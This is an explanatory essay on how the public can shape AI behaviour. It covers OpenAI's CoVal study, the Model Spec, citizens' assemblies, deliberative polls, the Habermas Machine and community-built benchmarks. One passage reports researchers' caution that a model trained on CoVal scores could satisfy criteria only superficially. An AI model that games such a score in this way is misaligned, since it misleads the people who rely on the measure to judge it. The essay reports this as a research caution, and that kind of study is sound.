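A score based on people's criteria should predict which answers they prefer. To test this, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 982 participants and 140 of the prompts. 685 participants had taken part in the original study, and 297 were new, from 31 countries.

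The researchers had a model produce two separate rewrites of the crowd's favourite answer to each prompt. One incorporated up to three of the crowd's criteria. The other went through the same number of revisions but aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Participants then ranked the original and both rewrites.

When answers were compared in pairs, individual participants preferred the one with the higher CoVal score just over 60% of the time. The researchers also combined everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt and measured concordance, the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring answer also ranked higher with the crowd. Concordance was 0.75 for the full set and 0.76 for the core set.

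The second measure is higher because it ignores how divided people were. If 70% of participants prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A counts as fully correct about the crowd but matches only 70% of individual choices. Even a score that predicted the crowd's ranking perfectly would therefore be wrong about many individuals. If every pair split 70 to 30 and the score favoured the majority's choice three times out of four, it would match individual choices 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real results.

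The appendix reports a less encouraging result for the original study's four answers. Concordance was only 0.61 for the full set and 0.58 for the core set, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the answers differed, but that difference may explain the result. The original answers took different views of how to respond, while the later ones were all versions of one popular answer. The score may work better for detecting whether an answer includes something people asked for than for choosing between rival values.

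CoVal is more useful for finding out why one answer scores higher than another. In one case, a user wanted to use forged papers and bribes to adopt a Guatemalan child. GPT-5's chat and thinking models both refused, but the thinking model scored higher because it explained the legal penalties and pointed the user to Guatemalan experts. Anyone who disagrees with a criterion can remove it and see whether the models' ranking changes. Hitzig and colleagues advise against treating the score as a target, since a model could learn to satisfy criteria superficially or pick up the crowd's biases.

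### How much weight the ratings can bear

OpenAI acknowledges several limits of the 2025 study, some more serious than others. The English requirement excluded most of the world's people, but the national samples would have been too small even without it. About 670 participants lived outside the United States, an average of 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The study therefore can't establish what Kenyans or Chileans want from a chatbot, though it included people from more countries than Anthropic's consultation, which was limited to the American public.

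Choosing the prompts gave OpenAI more control over the result. Participants could criticise how a model handled erotica or political persuasion because OpenAI had asked about those topics. They had no obvious way to raise an issue that the Spec didn't cover, whereas people using a wiki-survey can add a statement on almost anything.

OpenAI also never showed participants the final wording of the changes, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views in it. The company later persuaded 685 of the same people to rank rewritten answers, and could easily have asked them about the rewritten rules too.

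The most serious limit is that participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another. They could support erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. That gives OpenAI a reason to delay acting on the support for erotica, but the same weakness applies to the preferences it did act on. OpenAI concludes that it needs methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate.

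### The Model Spec in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in public feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. It revised the Spec in August, mainly to clarify its principles for teenagers and how models should handle false premises, then revised it far more extensively in October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document now centred on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The division of authority remained much the same. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

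In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. He objects to OpenAI cutting back passages on loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring "style guidance", arguing that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style. He adds that few people would dispute the five values but that they often conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. CoVal contains hundreds of harder cases, along with people's reasons for preferring one answer over another.

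## Letting randomly chosen citizens deliberate

OpenAI's participants could support erotica or tailored political messages without hearing the case against them. Advocates of deliberation think this undermines most attempts to ask the public about AI, because pollsters and companies collect opinions before people have had a chance to form them. In five national polls in 2026, the share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Each pollster worded the question differently (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), so some of that spread may come from the wording rather than from what people think of AI. Frazier (2026) adds in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge a particular proposal.

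The alternative is to have people hear evidence and each other's views before they answer. Someone who wants AI to slow down might learn from an engineer what a slowdown would involve, then meet a nurse who hopes AI will shorten waiting lists. They may still want the slowdown, but they will know more about its drawbacks. Arnstein made an early version of this argument when she complained that poor mothers had asked for playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance was possible.

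Advocates also want to choose the participants by lot, partly to protect them from pressure. In *Citizens' Assemblies*, an episode of the Denizen podcast, DemocracyNext founder Claudia Chwalisz argues that people selected this way have no re-election to think about. They also need no campaign money, so they don't depend on donors. This is an advantage in AI policy, where a few very rich companies have a lot to gain from favourable rules. But lobbyists can still try to influence which witnesses the participants hear.

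Deliberation by randomly chosen citizens is well established outside AI. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for using random selection to govern AI.

### From the invitation to the official response

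A sponsor, usually a government, sets a question for the assembly and pays for the event. Organisers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers, and most people ignore them. The organisers then hold a stratified lottery among those who accept, drawing separately from different groups so that the final membership matches the population on traits such as age, region and education.

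Suppose 30,000 invitations produce 900 volunteers for 100 seats. Half the population has a degree, but 600 of the 900 volunteers do. To seat 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates, the organisers give each graduate volunteer a 50-in-600 chance, or about 8%, and each non-graduate a 50-in-300 chance, or about 17%. The assembly now matches the population on education, but it may differ on traits the organisers didn't balance. If people who accept the invitation are keener on technology than people who don't, the assembly will be keener than the population, unless organisers also ask about attitudes and balance the groups on the answers.

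Members then read briefing materials and question experts and campaigners from different sides. They discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, whose job includes keeping the most confident members from dominating. The groups draft recommendations, and the whole assembly votes on them. Finally, the sponsor responds. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 outright and weakened others. If the sponsor makes a promise before the members meet, the public can hold the sponsor to it, but can't force the sponsor to keep it.

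The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample, let its members deliberate, and survey them again. Participants do not make a collective recommendation. *California Considers*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll of more than 700 Californians on the future of their state. An online platform kept the discussion civil, encouraged everyone to speak, prompted participants to consider arguments on both sides, and helped them prepare questions for the full session.

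That poll also had two control groups, only one of which watched the video briefing. Suppose support for a proposal rises by 12 points among people who deliberate, 5 among those who only watch the video and 1 among those who do neither. The discussion and expert sessions then account for about 7 points, the video for 4, and outside events such as news coverage for 1. Without the control groups, a sponsor could mistake the effect of a persuasive video for the effect of discussion.

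### What companies and governments have tried

Meta has sponsored the largest deliberations on technology. Its first forum, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality platform, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Stanford's lab ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, on topics such as what chatbots should disclose to users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep data.

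The 2023 forum took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became more positive about AI's effect on society as they deliberated. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behaved like humans or drew on a user's past conversations, as long as the company told users about it. That condition is more useful to a developer than a simple yes or no. However, the choice of briefing materials and experts is especially important here, because the sponsor sells AI and participants' views shifted in its favor.

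Meta had no obligation to follow the forums' results. In September 2025, after press reports about Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, Siu complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that the same small groups of people often decide in private how AI behaves. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that ran the forums, and would have had less reason to complain if Meta had made the forums a regular part of writing its rules. Landemore also describes the AI forums as one-off pilots for measuring sentiment.

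Stanford's lab later organised an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. The participants came from the United States and India. A joint forum helps because a company that follows restrictive public advice on its own may lose customers to a rival that ignores it. But a joint forum also makes it easier for each company to wait for the others to act.

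In 2024, Taiwan's government ran a panel on scam advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that officials sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what the country should do. They then chose 447 people to mirror the population and seated them at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions. A member had to persuade the nine others at the table before an idea could advance.

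Requiring all nine people to agree is demanding. If 80% of the public already supports an idea, the chance that nine randomly chosen people all support it is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Most ideas could therefore advance only if people changed their minds or gave way. That can happen because the discussion was good or because the table grew impatient with a lone holdout.

In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. The panel probably made it easier to impose duties on powerful foreign platforms, but the government was already under pressure to act on the scams. Even so, the panel addressed one specific problem and had a legislature ready to act, which gave it a much clearer route to a decision than Meta's forums had.

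### When anyone can join

California's programme, Engaged California, used a different method. The Governor's Office invited every resident to sign up and describe how AI was affecting their work, what they thought it would do to the economy and what the state should do (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The state then planned to select a smaller group that reflected California's workforce for live discussions.

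More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The state published its findings on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the best-supported themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of these is mainly about jobs, which the questionnaire had asked about, so participants in an open process can evidently raise concerns beyond the sponsor's question.

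The same account opens with the claim that "Californians want a say" in how AI is built, used and governed. The 2,700 participants surely wanted a say, because they had signed up to take part, but it is much harder to know whether the other 39 million residents do.

Suppose 10% of Californians are very worried about data centres, and these people are five times as likely as everyone else to sign up. Their share of the participants will be:

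(0.10 × 5) / (0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.50 / 1.40 ≈ 36%

With 2,700 participants, the usual margin of error around that figure is about two percentage points, so the result looks precise even though it overstates the worry by a factor of more than three. Recruiting 27,000 people in the same way would shrink the margin of error without correcting the overstatement. The state could weight the answers by age and income, but this wouldn't help if worried people sign up more often in every age and income group.

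Random invitations don't eliminate this problem, since people can refuse them. But they give everyone on the list a chance of taking part, and organisers can count the refusals and follow up with groups that rarely reply. A resident who never hears about an open call has no chance of taking part. According to Government Technology, the programme's findings depend on the quality of the state's outreach. Balancing a discussion group drawn from such volunteers would correct the mix of occupations or ages, but the members would still be people who wanted to talk to the state about AI.

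An open call is better suited to finding problems than to measuring opinion. If one warehouse worker describes a scheduling system that cancels shifts without notice, officials should look into it whether or not the worker is typical. Tang argues in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that a random sample saves time, but that even a global sample of 10,000 would leave most people uninvited, so they need other places to contribute.

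Self-selection also mattered less in the programme's first pilot, on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, because the state wanted to hear from people the fires had affected. An opinion article in the Miami Herald reports that more than 900 of them left over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. It credits their plan with shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Officials would probably have considered all three after a major fire anyway, so the article can't show how much the plan affected their decisions.

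Governor Newsom's May 2026 executive order on AI directs departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. This is firmer than Meta's position, but it lets each department judge what is practicable.

People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (2026) reports that six universities let students help make their rules on AI. Students have to live under those rules, and a university can adopt most of them without waiting for a legislature. Because the rules apply only to their own campus, the students don't need to claim that they speak for a whole country. Universities would still need a fair way to choose who takes part if the rules were to reflect more than the views of the keenest students.

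### Letting a model write the group's statement

Large deliberations are expensive because their small groups need facilitators and someone to write up what they agreed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can now synthesise the discussions of tens of thousands of people, still meeting in small groups, and that this solves the problem of panels with only tens or hundreds of members being unrepresentative. The second claim is too strong, because a larger panel reduces random error but not the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to accept the invitation.

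An early test of whether a model could do the writing came from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which appeared in *Science* in 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate Jürgen Habermas. It worked as follows:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
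2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election to choose one.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to produce a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The successful statements followed the majority's position but also included dissenting views. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

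A 56% preference is only a little better than chance, and the human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals. The result still matters for cost, because a system that only matched a human mediator could serve thousands of groups at once. But the members never spoke to each other. They read and criticised a statement that a model had written, and didn't question witnesses or hear why another member disagreed. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could move towards agreement on something false. The experiment is much stronger evidence for using AI to draft a group's statement than for using it to replace the discussion.

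A model's summary can also introduce values that nobody in the group holds. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies. A Kenyan or Indian group would have good reason to check how such a model had summarised the group's discussion of religion or family.

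### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and both promised independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, similar to what employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the companies still can't simply agree to slow down, because each lab fears the others and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. The two rivalries are connected, because American labs and officials use the danger of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules.

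Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and takes the hare only after losing faith in the others.

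Some invented payoffs for one lab with a single rival show the difference:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. With four independent rivals, any one of which could ruin the slowdown by racing, the lab would need to be just over 90% confident that each will slow down. Nobody has to punish the labs in this game, but each one needs very good evidence that the others will slow down.

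Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some verification. But the labs would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, which is unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. A national government couldn't be the witness either, because it is in the race. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

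The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every level of trust, and no witness could change that. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests a payoff much closer to 5 than to 3. An assembly might help change that view by making the shared danger harder to dismiss, but it would be working through persuasion rather than assurance.

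The members would also depend on experts to tell them whether a lab had kept its promise. They could credibly say how much risk is acceptable, since that is a value judgement and they have no stake in any lab. But whether a model exceeds that level is a technical finding, and the Chinese government would want to know who had inspected the model. Recruitment would be difficult too, because an assembly could hardly represent humanity without Chinese members, and their government could influence who attended and what they felt free to say.

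Landemore had set out a broader plan a month earlier. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which reach hundreds of millions of people, to ask users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft global constitution within months, with regional results kept separate where people disagree. People from around the world would then discuss and revise the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

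Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users may not represent everyone, but compares it to early democratic constitutions, which were written by men without women and corrected by later generations. This is only partly reassuring, since the correction often took more than a century. No court would enforce the final text, but Landemore expects it to gain force as governments and campaigners invoke it, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

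Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by about thirty organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. It has focused on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties that met in Geneva in July 2026.

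The campaign published a white paper that month, held events in Geneva and announced a Partnership Hub on Participatory AI. On 31 July it published practical steps for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue, which suggests it had not yet secured a formal one. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. So far, it has built a network and some of the structures for participation, but it is still far from securing citizens a right to put recommendations to governments and get an answer.

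### Mandate, agenda and time

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects that an assembly has no authority over people who didn't take part. Voters can't remove members chosen by lottery the way they can remove a politician. Nor can they assume that the members think as they do, because members who change their minds after a week of evidence may no longer share the public's views, however carefully the organisers chose them. Lafont thinks that if such a group had the power to decide, everyone else would have to defer to it blindly.

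Defenders can reply that the assembly shows what the public would think if it had the same time and information as the assembly's members. That is a good reason to listen to the assembly, but a citizen who has heard none of the evidence may reasonably ask why a hypothetical opinion should overrule their actual one. Giving someone else the final decision answers this objection better. Ireland's assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and the law changed only after 66% of voters backed the change in a 2018 referendum. Landemore's plan includes referendums for a similar purpose, and Lafont accepts assemblies that inform or challenge the public without binding it.

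The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* takes the objection further, arguing that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary panels and should study the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a patients' group, for example, can still ask what happened to an AI assembly's recommendations a year after the assembly has voted and disbanded.

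Whoever organises an assembly can also influence its answer through the question, the briefing and the witnesses. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans that would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Members would choose from a pool supplied partly by AI labs rather than write the constitutions themselves. Experts from government and industry would compile the materials for a three-month briefing beforehand. Even if the council chose independently, the pool might not include the option its members would have preferred.

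Organisers can reduce this power by putting critics on the committee that approves the briefing, and by letting members call their own witnesses or reject the question. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 2103, a bill on Engaged California, describes a rule that keeps outside funders from taking part in choosing topics or deliberating. The bill also provides for annual reports on who participated, how organisers found them and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a more general check, a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic an organisation's AI decisions are. These measures make a biased agenda easier to spot, though someone still has to choose the first question.

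A more practical difficulty is that deliberation is slow. France's climate convention took about nine months, and an AI company can release several models in that time. Landemore proposes starting with a quick consultation and replacing its results later, but people tend to get used to the first results, especially if companies have already trained models on them.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) suggests avoiding much of the problem by having an assembly set limits on what officials may do before an emergency, then review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. The assembly might decide, for example, how strong the evidence of danger must be before a regulator can halt a training run, and how long the halt may last without fresh approval. Officials could then apply those limits within hours, and the public would already know what they were allowed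 to do.

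## Eliciting values from affected communities

A citizens' assembly that mirrors the public will include few of the people a particular AI system is most likely to harm. Suppose a government invites 100 citizens to discuss fraud-detection software for a benefit that 1% of the population receives. On average, only one member will be a claimant, and the other 99 will have almost all the votes, even if they listen sympathetically.

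In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that designers should give priority to people whose identity, job or income puts them at the highest risk from a system. Sampling the general public can dilute these people's concerns with the opinions of others who have much less at stake.

### What they know and what they are owed

People who live with a problem often notice things that outsiders miss. *WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, gives the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Policymakers and developers wanted it to reduce racial disparities, but they overlooked other things that mattered to the community. Residents objected, and the city never adopted the software.

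People also notice different things depending on their position. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants each mapped the organisations around a public algorithm called Avola and added what its entry in an algorithm register had left out. Staff from civil-society groups, for instance, asked about complaints channels and technical details. With only six maps, it is hard to tell whether such differences came from people's jobs or their individual interests, but the register clearly had gaps that outsiders could find.

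If a faulty score can leave a family unable to pay rent, that family has a stronger claim to a say over the software than someone it will never affect. This argument from exposure to harm doesn't depend on what the family knows.

These arguments support different kinds of involvement. Suppose a researcher spent a year with welfare claimants and wrote down everything the claimants knew about the benefits system. If only their knowledge mattered, the welfare office could read the report and set its cut-off without inviting any claimants to take part. It would want to hear from people with varied experience, including caseworkers, and could stop once interviews turned up nothing new. But if the office owes claimants a say, they would need influence over the cut-off itself and some way of choosing who speaks for them.

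Young predicts that input from the people closest to the risks will produce specific changes that also protect everyone else. This is often right, since a clearer appeals process, for example, helps anyone who has to appeal. But interests can conflict. Benefit claimants might want the cut-off for flagging fraud set so high that the benefits office misses most of it, at taxpayers' expense. Claimants' exposure to harm is a good reason to give their views extra weight, but not to ignore everyone else's.

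Dilution is most worrying for small groups. A sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. With so few, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, too large for a useful estimate of what the group thinks.

The same sample would include enough people from larger groups for a pollster to report their views separately, such as about 500 women and, in the United States, more than 100 Black respondents. Their views are missing from the results only when organisers average all responses together or, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, don't track race. Separate recruitment is therefore essential for small communities, while for large ones its main advantage is the chance to talk at length.

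### From comments on chatbot answers to rules

Google DeepMind provided the early model for such conversations about chatbots. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions, with different people in each, between December 2022 and March 2023.

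The researchers first asked four specialists in online abuse, one for each group, to list common kinds of harmful speech. They then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, producing hundreds of conversations for each kind. They picked six to ten of these conversations per session that seemed neither harmless nor grossly offensive, so that participants would have something to debate.

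Participants rated each answer for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again. In each group's first session, the moderator asked what the samples had missed, and the researchers used the replies to choose samples for the second session.

Next, two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. When one participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept rules that only one of them had identified, then merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Finally, four experts checked whether the wording matched what participants had said.

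Bergman and colleagues compared the result with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into ten categories, some rules into more than one. Six of the categories show most of the contrast:

| Share of each set concerned with | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 11% | 31% | 38% | 73% |
| Honesty about being an AI and what it can do | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
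| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The researchers suggest that people whose experiences others often dismiss may especially want a chatbot not to dismiss them. Developers had chosen their categories partly for convenience. *Desired behaviors* quotes Anthropic researchers who said in 2021 that they picked "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words were "simple and memorable".

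But the table is weak evidence that marginalised groups want something different from other people. The researchers had removed the most toxic samples, so participants had little reason to propose rules about the worst harms. The study also had no comparison group of average Americans. A broad sample of the public that Anthropic consulted later in 2023 also put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality than the company had, so the difference may be between developers and everyone else.

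The transcripts are better evidence of local knowledge. One sample conversation included the explanation that African Americans were underrepresented in tech because fewer had computers and internet access. A participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that state administrations don't provide the same services to black schools. In another sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years as a software engineer meant the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage someone from pursuing higher education.

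Some of this knowledge was lost when the comments became rules. Bergman and colleagues use the remark about black schools to show that participants wanted more context, and several of the rules express that wish in general terms. But an instruction to note that an issue is nuanced can't teach a model how services differ between schools. A narrower rule, such as the one based on the Latino groups' objection to the term "illegal aliens", loses much less of what participants said. The researchers didn't train a model on the rules, and they say it is not yet known whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do.

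### Starting from people's own conversations

STELA's participants could react only to conversations that someone else had chosen. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to remove that constraint by letting people talk to a model about whatever they liked and then name the qualities they saw in its answers. The researchers wanted to find "axes", the dimensions on which a community would want to judge a model.

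The researchers tested this on a history assistant for high-school students, with 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India. To avoid leading participants, they used training examples from an unrelated subject. The MIT group asked the assistant about topics such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about topics such as colonial rule and Kashmir. Participants labelled the assistant's answers, grouped their labels and then met to agree on a list.

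Participants described the same text in very different ways. The MIT students' labels for a short account of Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students meant racial and cultural framing, a difference that a count of the labels would not show.

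The MIT group ended up with six axes and the Indian group with 11. Both wanted sources, empathy and answers pitched at the right level of difficulty. Only the Indian list included the school of thought behind an answer, so that teachers could show students rival interpretations of the same facts. A general standard such as "helpfulness" would be unlikely to reveal this useful request.

However, a developer can't tell from an axis alone what the model should do. The MIT group's list includes geographic breadth, which the group defines as the question of whether an answer should cover only what is relevant to the user's location or give a global view. One participant thought a US student asking about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington, but that someone asking who invented printing should also learn about printing outside the West. These two examples would be more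 useful to a developer than the axis.

The pilot also shows how hard it is to find the right community. The model's instructions described students in India, but neither group consisted of high-school students or their teachers. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose participants to represent anyone, so the lists are evidence about the procedure, not about what Indians or Americans want.

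Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, started from people's ordinary use of chatbots and asked how users might correct a model themselves. They recruited 12 academics who used chatbots as research assistants, or were willing to. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of answers that didn't fit the situation. Each participant then attended one of four three-hour workshops, where they identified which values were at risk, chose images to express how they wanted to work with the model, and sketched controls for doing so.

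One participant had asked a chatbot for advice on a mental health study, and it suggested that excluding people in crisis would conflict with the study's commitment to lived experience. That participant's group aimed to work "carefully and responsibly" with vulnerable people, and the participant designed a display that would show the model's assumptions about research. Another participant had asked about antislavery movements and received mostly American material. Others proposed a map showing which countries an answer drew on, sliders for competing values and a button for telling the model to shut up.

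Some participants wanted to use the model less rather than correct it. They treated refusing to use it as a legitimate response, and one suggested a daily limit. This preference would be difficult to discover by asking people to pick the best of several answers.

For many of their controls, participants struggled to explain how the control would work, and Arzberger and colleagues recognise that user control could shift work from companies to users. One diarist didn't know any tricks for writing better prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". The approach also doesn't help people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as welfare claimants, who can't adjust the settings on a caseworker's system.

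### From one worry to a design requirement

Most of these exercises came after someone had built a model. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, consulted people about a tool that existed only as drawings. The proposed app would use residents' photographs of their homes, along with weather and satellite data, to estimate wildfire risk. In the mock-up, a house scored 72 out of 100, with an uncertainty of ±10 points.

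Thirty residents of Los Angeles County completed a survey, seven of them during a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025. Two-thirds said they were likely or very likely to use the app. Respondents also mentioned risks that a photograph of one house might miss, including eucalyptus trees, vacant lots and neighbours who don't maintain their property. Nineteen of the 29 people who answered a question about obstacles said cost might stop them acting on the app's advice.

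The researchers organised the findings into what they call an AI Value Map. Each of its nine rows names a value, the evidence for it, one or more design requirements and what might go wrong if developers ignore them. This makes it possible to follow one worry from beginning to end:

1. A survey respondent wrote, "Maybe selling my info to insurance companies."
2. The researchers combined this with the 18 of 28 respondents who had selected privacy or data security as a concern, and named the value "privacy boundaries".
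3. They concluded that the app should explain its use of data in plain language before anyone uploads a photograph, and let residents view and delete what it stores.
4. They added that the app should not share photographs or results with any third party without separate, explicit consent. A related row keeps the app independent of insurers by default, while letting residents export their own records.

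The last step also reflects the views of other participants, who hoped that evidence of a well-kept house might help them keep their insurance. Seven in 30 said they would share a result with an insurer. Consent may not protect the person who made the original comment, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. An insurer could decline to renew a policy unless the homeowner exported the score, and few people would be able to refuse. Someone worried about this might have preferred to ban insurers from using the scores.

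The map at least lets a reader see where the researchers made that choice. As in value sensitive design, the researchers gathered their evidence early, while changes were still easy to make. But the requirements came from the research team, which plans to refine them with residents later.

The participants were also less affected by wildfires than the project's purpose might suggest. The researchers designed the study around the January 2025 fires in Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades, but only three respondents lived in Pasadena and none lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. About five in six had never had to evacuate because of a wildfire or had property damaged by one. Their answers are useful for improving an app aimed at the whole county, but if people should be heard because they are exposed to harm, survivors of those fires have a much stronger claim.

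### Writing the test

A community can also influence a model by deciding how to test it. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2026) describes Samiksha, a project that did this for health chatbots in India. Microsoft Research India ran the project in mid-2025 with CIP and Karya, an organisation that provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

The team interviewed five civil-society groups that work on health, most of which had already launched chatbots, and used their advice to define nine categories of questions, from maternal health to elderly care. Fifteen paid workers then drew on their own lives to write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One worker asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another asked what to do when older women at home said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevented it. Questions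 like these include family pressure and conflicting advice, which exam-style medical tests usually leave out.

Three language models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had helped write the questions, judged the answers. Two models also judged them. Each AI judge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The two AI judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40.

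The problem arose partly because the AI judges gave nearly every answer high marks, which left little variation to compare. People were harsher about missing information and clumsy language. Human judges preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, while scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o favored Sarvam-M, an Indian model, so a charity relying on GPT-4o might have picked a chatbot that its users liked less. Newer models may be better judges, but a developer would need human ratings like these to find out.

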